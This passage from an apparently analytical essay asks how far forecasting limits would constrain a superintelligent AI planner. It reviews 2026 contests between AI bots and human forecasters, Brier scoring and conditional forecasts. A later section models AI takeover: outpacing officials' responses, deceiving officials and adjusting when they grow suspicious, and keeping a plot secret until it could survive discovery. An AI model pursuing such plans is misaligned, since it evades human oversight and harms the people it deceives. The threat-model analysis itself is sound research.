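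Margins like this make little difference to one building site but more to something that has to grow. If every part of a robot economy needed 11 per cent more equipment to produce the same output, its doubling time would rise from one year to about 1.11 years. After ten years it would be 515 times its original size instead of 1,024, which is still extremely fast growth even though the planner can't foresee any breakdowns.

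### AI against human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need to learn from real use to slow AI down. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple software. They believe that some fields have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) quotes their prediction.

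Results from 2026 cast some doubt on this. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a match between professional forecasters and bots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers a second benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports on the summer Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and machines.

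| Test in 2026 | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus match, January to May | Ten professionals as a team against a team of leading bots, on 99 questions | Humans ahead by 1.25 points, within the margin of error |
| Metaculus Cup, spring | Open contest | Humans first and second, an AI third |
| ForecastBench, July | AI systems against superforecasters' results from 2024 | Several AI systems statistically level |
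| Metaculus Cup, summer | Open contest, decided on 5 September | AIs first, second and fifth |

The summer Cup was the first seasonal Cup that an AI won. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning.

None of these tests shows bots clearly beating the best humans. In the Metaculus match, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best, and a contest with so few questions involves a lot of luck. A bot from Preseen came third in spring but missed the top five in summer. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares steadily improving machines with a human result that hasn't been updated since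 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this weakness and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

AI now forecasts roughly as well as the professionals, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Many of the questions were also about things like oil prices and car deliveries, not geopolitics. But the professionals had led the bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the gap almost closed in about a year. If the bots now stop improving, that will be good evidence that people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Astral Codex Ten expects a decisive answer within two years.

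### Winning without being accurate

A forecaster can beat every human and still often be wrong, so headroom above human skill doesn't imply omniscience. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

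Suppose that in a certain kind of election the favourite wins 70 per cent of the time, and nobody can discover anything more. A human who forecasts 60 per cent scores 0.22 on average. A superintelligence that forecasts 70 per cent scores 0.21, which is the best possible. It will win any long enough tournament, but the favourite will still lose three elections in ten. Tournaments so far have not shown how much of the remaining error in political forecasts is unavoidable in this way.

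The financial results are impressive but don't settle the question either. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Multiplying his money by the same factor again would have made him more than $100 billion. Astral Codex Ten asked him whether that was possible, and he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were competing for the rest. Much of the advantage came from checking hundreds of markets quickly. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis by Dominus (2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had convincingly beaten the market price they were given.

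A planner also needs conditional forecasts, such as what a government will do if the planner buys a port and what it will do otherwise. These are harder than the forecasts most tournaments test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Their skill at forecasting many years ahead is also unproven. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which would matter to a planner whose main rival was another AI.

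### Which plans depend on foresight

Sotala answers that an AI doesn't need a single "superplan" for conquering the world. Expert players can't work out a whole game from the first move either, but they win by responding better as it develops. If officials take three days to answer each move and the planner takes an hour, it can revise its plan 72 times before they respond once. This advantage is largest in hacking and other contests inside computers. It is smaller in a contest over factories, where the planner may decide in a second to move its machine tools but then have to wait a week for the lorries.

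Long-range prediction of people matters most when the planner gets only one attempt and can't intervene afterwards, as when an AI releases a message and then loses contact with the world. Suppose its plan needed ten people in turn to decide as it expected, and it could predict each decision with 90 per cent accuracy. The plan would work about 35 per cent of the time. If the AI stayed in contact and could recover from four out of five wrong predictions, the plan would work about 82 per cent of the time, even though its predictions were no more accurate.

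The best-known takeoff stories mostly allow for such corrections. The AI in AI 2027 talks to officials and workers every day, so it can see when someone becomes suspicious and change what it says. In Bostrom's story of solar panels and launchers covering the Earth within weeks, humans can no longer interfere, so the machine doesn't need to predict them. A plot is more vulnerable if it has to stay secret for years before the AI is strong enough to survive discovery, because one unexpected audit could end it and the AI might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

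Opponents can also make themselves harder to predict. If a guard tosses a coin to decide which of two gates to watch, even a superintelligence will pick the unguarded gate only half the time. It could send an intruder to each gate to be sure of getting one past, but it would lose the other and alert the guard.
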